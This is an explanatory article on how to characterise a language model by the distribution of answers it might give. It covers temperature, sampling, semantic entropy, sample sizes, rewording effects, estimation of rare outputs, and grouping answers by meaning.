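# Answer distributions: judging a language model by all the answers it might give

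## What a model's answer distribution is

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each short piece of text that could come next. Chatbots use these probabilities to build their replies one piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The *answer distribution* for a prompt is the set of all answers the model could give to it under fixed settings, together with the probability of each. A single reply is one *sample* from that distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) observe in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that people often treat that reply as the only one the model could have given. The alternative is to ask the question many times, each time with no memory of the earlier answers, and look at how often different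 answers occur.

### From a prompt to a token

The pieces are called *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

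Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-service agent with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes from column to column. Percentages are rounded.

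| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature piles probability onto the leading token and a high one evens things out, but the ranking never changes.

The software now has to pick a token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but it sometimes hits the others. In practice, the software uses a pseudo-random number instead of a dart. It appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. In this basic picture, only the choice of token is random,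 because the same model, text and arithmetic always produce the same scores. Hydari and Iqbal list several reasons the scores can shift slightly between calls to a hosted service, such as which other requests the server happens to process in the same batch.

Most chat services also throw out the least probable tokens before the draw. Long answers make this necessary. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one. The rest of the answer then has to continue from that mistake.

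One can also take the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. The result is the *greedy answer*, which sampling approaches as the temperature goes to zero.

### From tokens to whole answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

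The greedy answer is not always the most probable one, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, while an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities at every step. Suppose a model starts its reply with "It" with probability 0.5 and with "Canberra" with probability 0.4. After "It" comes "is" with probability 0.6, then "Canberra" with probability 0.8, and then the answer ends. If the reply starts with "Canberra", it ends there with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding writes "It is Canberra", which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. It never reaches the one-word answer "Canberra", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because "It" is the more probable first word. Sampling from these probabilities would return "Canberra" more often than the greedy answer.

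The greedy answer can also be a rare one. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of twenty steps, the greedy answer has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Sampling from the same model would produce that answer about one time in eight, and might produce a much longer greedy answer only one time in a million.

Sampling avoids this problem because it draws each token given the ones before it, so the finished answer comes out with exactly the probability that the product assigns to it. Changing the temperature or cutting off improbable tokens changes the distribution, and the samples are then exact draws from the new one. The definition above says "under fixed settings" because a model has a separate answer distribution for each configuration, even when the prompt is the same.

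Nobody can write such a distribution out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ strings of twenty tokens. In practice, researchers estimate the distribution by sampling answers and counting how often each one appears.

As Aboulalaâ points out, a high value for one of these probabilities means that the answer is typical, not that it is correct. Training adjusts a model to assign high probability to text like the text it has seen, and the training objective does not measure whether that text is true. Whether the typical answer also tends to be correct varies with the question and has to be tested.

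### Many strings, one meaning

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" in ten fresh conversations and gets the answers below. The answers are invented to keep the calculations simple. A strong model would name Canberra almost every time.

| Sample | Answer | City named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra. | Canberra |
| 2 | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Canberra |
| 3 | Sydney. | Sydney |
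| 4 | It's Canberra. | Canberra |
| 5 | Australia's capital is Canberra. | Canberra |
| 6 | That would be Melbourne. | Melbourne |
| 7 | Canberra is the capital. | Canberra |
| 8 | The capital is Sydney. | Sydney |
| 9 | Perth is the capital of Australia. | Perth |
| 10 | The capital city is Canberra. | Canberra |

Someone who asks once sees only one row of this table. Six times in ten that answer is Canberra, and the person will reasonably conclude that the model knows the capital. A benchmark that takes one answer per question would give the model full marks for this question on some runs and zero on others. If the shares in the table were the true probabilities, two people who each asked once would get different cities 58% of the time. Neither could detect the problem from the wording, since "Perth is the capital of Australia" is as unqualified as the other answers.

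A reader who gets "Sydney" can't tell from that one reply which kind of error the model is making. Some models would name Sydney every time, which is a *consistent error*. This model names Sydney on one try and Melbourne or Perth on another. This is *confabulation*, where the answer is both wrong and arbitrary. The two kinds of error need different remedies.

Counting strings does not help much either. No wording occurs twice in the table, so each string has a share of one tenth, and by that count the model has no preference at all. The preference appears only after someone groups the answers by what they mean. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, made this step precise. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

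$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

That sum gives a second distribution, over meanings instead of strings. In the example, it puts an estimated 0.6 on Canberra, 0.2 on Sydney and 0.1 each on Melbourne and Perth. A set of sampled answers with the same meaning is a *meaning group* ("semantic cluster" in many papers). Grouping looks trivial for city names but is harder in general. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the pair "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but share almost no characters.

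### Entropy

The standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, over strings or over meanings, is its *entropy*. An improbable outcome is more surprising than a probable one, and entropy is the average surprise of a draw:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If one answer has probability 1, the entropy is zero, because an observer learns nothing new from a draw. For a given number of possible answers, entropy is highest when all are equally probable. Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The base raised to the power of the entropy is easier to picture. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call it the effective number of responses, and for the coin it is 2.

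Grouping answers by meaning can lower the entropy, as an example from Kuhn and colleagues shows. A model asked for the capital of France gives three strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the strings are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats, or about 2.6 effective answers. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is 0.33, or about 1.4 effective answers. Entropy over meanings is called *semantic entropy*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later used it to detect confabulations.

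Entropy can also measure how training changes an answer distribution. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. The models behind chatbots are *post-trained*, which means developers have trained them further on example responses, on judgements of which of two responses is better, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This extra training tends to narrow the distribution. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and whole outputs grew more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages and finds that the amount of narrowing depends on the training data as well as the method, since the same method gave different results on different data. A narrow distribution may therefore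 reflect the model's training as much as the question.

### What a spread would mean

Naming four different cities in ten answers about Australia's capital is a bad sign because Australia has only one capital. The same spread would be harmless for another question. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight categories by what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses. Three of the eight are enough to show that whether a spread is bad depends on the question.

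The question "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer. If a model's answers differ in meaning, some of them are wrong, which suggests a gap in the model's knowledge. Agreement among the answers is weaker evidence that the model knows the right one. Liang and colleagues give the example of a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers all agreed and were all wrong.

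"Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. A model that has learned them all may well spread its answers across them, while a model that has learned only Spain will look certain. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Why Don't You Know?*. They rewrote 539 questions so that each had one version with a single right answer and another that accepted any of several, then tested sixteen measures of uncertainty on five models. Every measure got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when several answers were acceptable. Semantic entropy's score, for example, fell from 0.589 to 0.429 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one.

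They also wrote a third version of each question, with a key detail removed so that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. Spread in the answers to this version may come from the question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge, and the sensible response is to ask for the missing detail.

A model can keep giving the same answer even when a question has many right ones. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked for the name of a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept getting Zeus, in slightly different phrasings.

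A request for advice, such as "What is a good Mother's Day gift?", has no answer key. For opinion questions of the kind that pollsters ask, *Speak vs. Know* (2026) judges a model by how closely its distribution matches that of some group of people. By that standard, a spread of answers can be exactly right. However, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high entropy may reflect either real disagreement among people or unfounded uncertainty, and that a concentrated distribution is fine where people agree. Current models seem to concentrate their answers too much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered survey questions in the role of various described people, fifty times for each pairing of person and question. It gave the same answer all fifty times in 57 of 100 pairings, though real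 people who fit one short description would presumably disagree more.

### How practitioners look at distributions

Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers for 30 to 45 minutes each. Ten were PhD students, two were industry scientists and one was a faculty member, and all had hands-on experience evaluating model outputs. They said that single outputs had misled them about how a model behaves. To judge a prompt, they looked at several outputs, often five to ten, to "get a feel" for the range. Before she had programmatic access to ChatGPT, one interviewee recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviours. Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different model, which makes it hard to tell whether changing a prompt has had any effect.

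The interviews cannot establish how common these habits are, because the thirteen participants were mostly students and were recruited through one another's contacts. The interviewers also had some interest in hearing that one output is too few, since they were designing a tool for visualising many outputs at once and demonstrated a prototype in the same sessions. But the complaint fits earlier work that Reif and colleagues cite. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people write prompts and saw them stop as soon as they got the behaviour they wanted once, or drop a promising prompt after one failure.

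Interviewees wanted consistent answers for facts and varied ones for stories and synthetic data, much as the three kinds of question would suggest. One participant wanted the meaning or logic to stay consistent while the phrasing was free to vary.

The participants talked about "the distribution" and about its typical output, its spread and its outliers, but they had no shared definition of any of these for text. One called the judgement an "impression test". Text, unlike numbers, has no agreed measure of how far apart two items are. The participant who had enlisted her husband asked "Is that similar?" about a set of stories she had requested from a model about a boy and his pet. The plots varied widely, but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

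## How to draw the answers and how many to draw

A short program can collect ten answers about Australia's capital by sending the same question ten times. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because each configuration has its own distribution of answers.

### Settings that change the distribution

Providers sometimes update the model behind a name, so answers collected under the same name in March and June may come from two different distributions. A dated snapshot identifies the model more precisely. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) had ten models describe alien creatures and logged the snapshot behind each name, such as the 3 September 2026 version of GPT-6 Astra. It also gave each of the thirty runs per prompt its own random seed, since reusing a seed can return the same answer repeatedly.

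The prompt is everything the model reads, including any instruction about format. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever, fifty times at each of three temperatures. When the model could answer at length, its ranked lists put *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* highest overall, with *The Dark Side of the Moon* usually third or fourth. When told to give only a band and an album, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of runs and never named *Sgt. Pepper's*.

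Temperature had less effect in that experiment. Raising it from 0.8 to 2.0 lowered the leading album's share from 90% to 82%. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, raised the temperature of six models to the highest setting at which each still wrote coherently, and four showed no significant gain in variety. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, a higher temperature adds little to the probability of the others.

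Truncation can remove answers. A common form, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. For the toy customer-service agent in the previous section, at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three tokens and drops "Deny request", which had 2%. Someone could run the agent a million times with that setting without seeing a denial at that step, and would be wrong to conclude that the model gives denial no probability.

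Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With reasoning on, the probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the chains $r$ that the model might write first:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Each sample has to start from the beginning, because a model may be almost certain of its answer by the end of any one chain of reasoning and still reach different answers from different chains. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, posed each question in several equivalent wordings to six sizes of the open model Qwen3, with reasoning off and then on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, reasoning lowered accuracy on the original wording by only 3.0 points on average. But with reasoning on, the models got 25% of the questions right under more wordings than with it off, and 32% under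 fewer.

Every call needs a fresh context. In a continuing conversation, the first answer is part of the input for the second, so the model may repeat it or avoid it. Asking for ten answers in one reply has the same problem. Garcia-Lorite and Merino open a new client with no history for each run, though they concede that nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can verify that calls to it are statistically independent.

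### Why temperature 0 does not settle the answer

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time. Faghih and colleagues tested this by running the same wordings twice with greedy decoding, and the two runs differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The high end may be inflated because they cut answers off at 256 tokens for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In a larger rerun with 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K problems, 1.2% to 2.3% of results changed between right and wrong, depending on the model, with about as many changes in each direction.

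They attribute the flips to the software that runs the models. The small shifts in token scores usually come from rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order can depend on the server's load. This seldom matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

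### Asking again and asking differently

Answers can be drawn by repeating one question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", or by also asking it in other words, such as "Which city is Australia's capital?". Repetition measures the randomness of sampling under one wording, and rewording adds any variation that the wording causes.

Faghih and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of wording from the effect of random sampling. They took 150 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 102 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 150 math problems from GSM8K. They put each question into seven equivalent wordings and drew five answers per wording at temperature 0.7 from each of four models: GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. Then they compared how often two answers to the same question differed in correctness when the wording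 stayed the same and when it changed.

Answers to different wordings of a question disagreed more than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so the correctness of its answers could vary only slightly.

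Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and two other models and a separate classifier checked that they kept the original meaning. Human annotators read 1,072 pairs and agreed with those checks on 97% to 98%. If 2% of the TruthfulQA rewordings had changed the meaning, about 4% of pairs would include one of them, too few to explain a gap of more than ten points.

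The two rates also show how little there is to gain from sampling a few wordings many times. Suppose someone wants to know how often a model is right across all reasonable wordings of a question, and draws $k$ answers to each of $m$ wordings. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within one. Two independent right-or-wrong results differ with a probability of twice their variance, so the Qwen-3 8B rates imply a within-wording variance of about 0.033 and a between-wording variance of about 0.053. With those values, the 35 answers from seven wordings are worth about as much as ten answers to ten different wordings.

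Faghih and colleagues call the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly the question's *accessibility*, $A$. If someone tries $k$ wordings at random, the model answers at least one correctly with probability $1-(1-A)^k$, and all of them with probability $A^k$. A model with an accessibility of 0.5 on every question is right half the time, and so is a model with an accessibility of 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest. Given five wordings, the first model gets at least one right on 97% of questions, but all five right on only 3%. For the second model, both figures are 50%.

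In the experiment, using five wordings once each instead of one wording five times raised the rate of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points. It also lowered the rate of five successes out of five by 0.5 to 11.3 points. So resampling a single prompt makes a model look less capable and more reliable than it is for people who phrase things their own way.

The larger part of the study used greedy decoding on six benchmarks and more than twenty models. On TruthfulQA, the median model got 55% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility. In 53% of the pairs, the model that succeeded more often on at least one of five wordings succeeded less often on all five.

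Most of this movement doesn't show up in averages, as the same group had found in July. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models rewordings of questions from four benchmarks, again with greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 16.9% whether they scored the original wording or the most common result across wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

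In the paper, models gave conflicting results on up to 47% of questions, but not all of these conflicts came from changes in wording. The graders on the factual benchmarks used three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so a model that guesses wrongly once and declines once counts as conflicting. Qwen-3 1.7B conflicted on 47% of SimpleQA questions while answering only about 1% correctly. Server noise also contributes. In the October reruns, the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of GSM8K questions changed even though the wording stayed the same, and the July comparison would have attributed such changes to the wording. Larger Qwen3 models were also more consistent than small ones, so the strongest current models may well be more consistent than these figures suggest.

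Rewording the prompt also matters for open-ended tasks. AlienBench scores each creature a model describes from 0 to 10 by how many of its features differ from those of Earth animals. Changing the wording of the basic prompt shifted a model's average by a median of 1.21 points, while the ten models' overall scores span only 3.3 points. But Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen drew just ten descriptions per rewording, and descriptions vary enough that two batches of ten from the same wording would typically differ by around half a point.

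Whether to resample a prompt or reword it depends on what the estimate is for. A company that always sends a model the same prompt should resample that prompt. Someone who wants to estimate a model's knowledge, or the answers the public will get from it, should draw most of the answers from different wordings.

### How many answers

In the invented example, six of the ten answers named Canberra. The true probability could be quite far from 60%. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ among $n$ samples is

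$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Six out of ten gives an interval from 31% to 83%. The two answers naming Sydney give one from 6% to 51%. Even the ranking is unsettled: if the model were equally likely to name either city, a split at least as lopsided as six to two would turn up 29% of the time.

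An answer that never appears may still have a substantial probability. If its probability is $p$, then $n$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of roughly $3/n$, known as the rule of three. The table uses the exact bound.

| Samples | 95% interval when 60% of answers agree | 95% upper bound for an answer never seen |
|---|---|---|
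| 10 | 31% to 83% | 26% |
| 30 | 42% to 75% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 3.0% |
| 190 | 53% to 67% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 0.3% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples. The five to ten outputs that the interviewed researchers looked at are enough to notice that a model's answers vary, but too few to estimate by how much. Small samples also bias estimates of entropy, usually downwards.

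Drawing only ten answers per question is less of a problem for estimating an average over many questions. With ten answers to each of 500 questions, the errors on individual questions largely cancel, so the average share is precise even though the share for any single question is not. Faghih and colleagues found something similar for rewordings. Posing half the questions in two wordings each takes as many prompts as an ordinary benchmark run, and on five of their six benchmarks it estimated average accessibility about as precisely as it estimated accuracy.

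### The study that settled on 190

Bhattacharyya and colleagues drew 190 answers per prompt, far more than most studies do. They asked six models, in the role of an American, a Mexican or a Chilean, to rate on a scale from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express a given emotion in a given situation. To choose the number of answers, they collected 300 answers to one prompt they expected to produce varied ratings. They then drew two random subsets of size $n$ from that pool and compared them with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. They did this twenty times for each $n$ from 10 to 200 in steps of ten. They called the distribution stable at the smallest $n$ for which all twenty comparisons gave a p-value above 0.05. They repeated the procedure for each role and every model except Qwen, and the thresholds averaged 190.

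This rule does not measure stability. Both subsets come from the same pool, so there is no real difference to find. A test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 5% of the time, whether the subsets hold ten answers or two hundred. The chance that all twenty comparisons pass is therefore $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, at every size. The search should stop by $n = 50$ about nine times in ten and reach $n = 190$ only about once in 3,000 tries. An average threshold so close to the largest size tried is hard to explain with the rule as described.

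This reasoning would be doubtful even if there were a real difference to detect, because small samples often fail to reveal differences. A non-significant result at a small $n$ therefore doesn't show that the estimate is precise. The Mann–Whitney test can also miss differences in shape. For example, it could fail to detect a difference between a subset with all its ratings in the middle of the scale and one with its ratings split between the two ends.

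A sample of 190 answers is reasonable. It gives a share near 60% a margin of about seven points either way, and it is close in size to the human survey that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for comparison, which had about 200 people per country. For some prompts a model gave the same rating in all 190 runs. That result limits the probability of any other rating to 1.6%, while ten identical answers would only have limited it to 26%. A simpler way to choose the number is to decide what margin is acceptable and calculate how many samples it requires. In the worst case, a margin of ten points takes about 100 samples and a margin of five takes about 400.

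### Outputs too rare to see

Some outputs matter even when they are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times daily. They estimate that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by direct sampling takes on the order of a million samples. That many would produce about ten hits, so the estimate would still have a standard error of about a third of its value.

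If the rare output is one exact string and the token probabilities are available, you can calculate its probability without sampling by multiplying them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this product. But a behaviour such as writing something toxic covers far too many strings to add up their probabilities.

Liu and colleagues instead use a method from physics simulations. The computer starts many answers to one prompt, gives them equal weights that add up to one, and pauses them partway. It uses the model's internal activity to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. It then copies answers in the promising groups and discards some in the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total. After several rounds the answers finish, and the estimated probability of the behaviour is the combined weight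 of the answers that show it.

In an invented example, 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. The computer replaces those two with fifty copies in total, which share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy carries 0.0004. If three copies go on to show the behaviour and no other answer does, the estimated probability of the behaviour is 0.0012. At that probability, 100 ordinary samples would miss the behaviour entirely 89% of the time.

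Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however badly the computer sorts the answers. Bad sorting only makes the estimate noisier, although a noisy run can easily return zero. The automated scorer that determines which finished answers count is a more serious source of error. If the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an estimate for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers will consist almost entirely of those mistakes.

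Another approach is to sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A good alteration is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide for altering the model would be the probability, at each point in an answer, that the rare event will go on to happen. Before the first token, this is the same probability we are trying to estimate. Training a guide on examples is also hard, because an event with probability $p$ occurs only about once in $1/p$ ordinary runs.

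A related approach varies the input instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a model that always picks its top token, and estimates how often random inputs from a given source would make it produce a particular token. One family of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token and reweights them by how common they are. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero. The other family records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often activations from that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ recordings into $n^2$ artificial ones but assumes that the two parts vary independently.

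Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The input search often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to estimate too high, because real activations are not independent in the way it assumes. Their own method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be the product of six one-in-ten chances. When over- and underestimates counted equally, their method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could score better because it errs on the high side, and a safety auditor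 might reasonably prefer it for that reason. However, all of these models are tiny, and the tests covered single tokens rather than whole harmful answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a whole deployment. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it draws out the unwanted behaviour. The paper uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in ten million, ten are above one in a million, and one is above one in 100,000. Each tenfold rise in the probability leaves a tenth as many queries. If the pattern continues, the highest elicitation probability among a million queries should be about 1%, far above any in the test.

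The forecast depends on that condition and on the test queries resembling the ones users will send. The paper leaves checking the fit of the tail and adding uncertainty estimates to future work. It expresses hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. It also suggests updating the forecast during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability so far. This would help more if the mix of queries changes gradually than if a working jailbreak spreads online overnight.

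## Deciding which answers mean the same

A researcher has to group the collected answers by meaning before counting them. This is easy to do by eye for ten answers about a capital city, but with ten answers to each of 500 questions, the researcher needs an automatic *equivalence test*, a procedure that decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

### The standard procedure

The usual test counts two answers as the same only if each *entails* the other. One statement entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "Canberra, which is inland" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not entail that the city is inland, so a strict test counts them as different answers.

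The test must also include the question, because a name like "Canberra" entails nothing by itself. As an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", it entails "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

Farquhar and colleagues build the groups one answer at a time:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group.
3. If the two entail each other, add the answer to that group.
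4. If the answer matches no group, start a new group with it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no answers are left.

In the Australia example, "Canberra." starts the first group and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." joins it. "Sydney." doesn't match, so it starts a second group. "That would be Melbourne." matches neither "Canberra." nor "Sydney.", so it starts a third, and a later answer naming Perth starts a fourth. The groups end up with six, two, one and one answers. This grouping takes 13 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45.

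Checking only one member of each group is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Automatic tests aren't always transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, avoids this by linking every pair of answers that entail each other and then grouping all answers connected by a chain of links. However, a single wrong link can merge two groups.

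A model looks more certain than it is when the test wrongly merges answers, and less certain when it wrongly splits them. Suppose the test wrongly matches "Sydney." with "Canberra." In the step-by-step procedure, "Sydney." joins the Canberra group, raising that group's share from 60% to 70%, and "The capital is Sydney." later starts its own group. If the software instead merges chains of links, the same mistake puts all eight Canberra and Sydney answers together, for a share of 80%. But if the test's only mistake is failing to match "The capital of Australia is Canberra." with "Canberra.", the longer answer gets its own group and Canberra's share drops to 50%.

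### Which test to use

A *natural language inference* (NLI) model is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues tried one called DeBERTa, attaching the question to each answer before comparing the answers. They also tried general-purpose language models, giving them the question and two answers and asking for one of the same three labels. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

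A language model can also group all the answers in one call. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that lists the answers and tells the model to give each one a group number. The prompt also tells the model to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same group as that sentence without "I guess". Ignoring hedging is sensible when counting how often each city is given as the answer, but it would be a mistake in a study of how certain a model sounds.

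Some tasks allow a simpler test. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), two responses to a multiple-choice question match if they pick the same option, and two responses to a maths problem match if their final results are mathematically equal, regardless of the reasoning before the answer. This test takes little compute and is transitive. For trivia questions, the nearest equivalent is to compare the strings while ignoring case and punctuation, which counts paraphrases as different. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used this kind of string matching and found that scores from ten samples did no better than scores from five on three models. Counting paraphrases as different might have caused that result, so the paper repeated the analysis with an entailment test and found that ten samples still did no better.

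Answers can also be grouped by their *embeddings*. A sentence encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts about similar things have similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 for identical directions and around 0 for unrelated ones. Answers whose similarity exceeds a threshold go in the same group. The encoder processes each answer once, while an entailment test has to run separately for each comparison. But this method needs a well-chosen threshold. *HEDGE* picks the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which requires questions with known answers.

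It's also possible to skip the groups and work with degrees of similarity. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe several scores of this kind. One, from Lin and colleagues, gives a fractional count of meanings:

$$U = \sum_i \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from all the pairwise similarities (the normalized Laplacian). If the answers fall into cleanly separated groups, $U$ is the number of groups, so it would be 4 for the Australia example. For two answers with similarity $a$, $U$ is $2/(1+a)$, if each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. Two identical answers therefore count as one meaning, two unrelated ones as two, and two with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.33. The score needs no threshold, but it doesn't give the share of any particular answer, so someone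 who wants to know how often the model names Canberra still has to form groups.

### How well the tests agree with people

McCabe and colleagues checked several tests against human judgement. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one right answer, like "Name a continent on Earth". A human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer, leaving 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where that person found several meanings, entailment judged by a language model matched the person's sorting on 84% of answer pairs, and entailment judged by an NLI model matched it on 85%. Embeddings matched it on 82% with a strict distance limit, but only 66% with a limit three times as loose.

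An error rate of 15% is less serious than it sounds because the errors are not independent. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so about seven would be wrong, but taking just one Canberra answer out of its group of six makes five pairs wrong.

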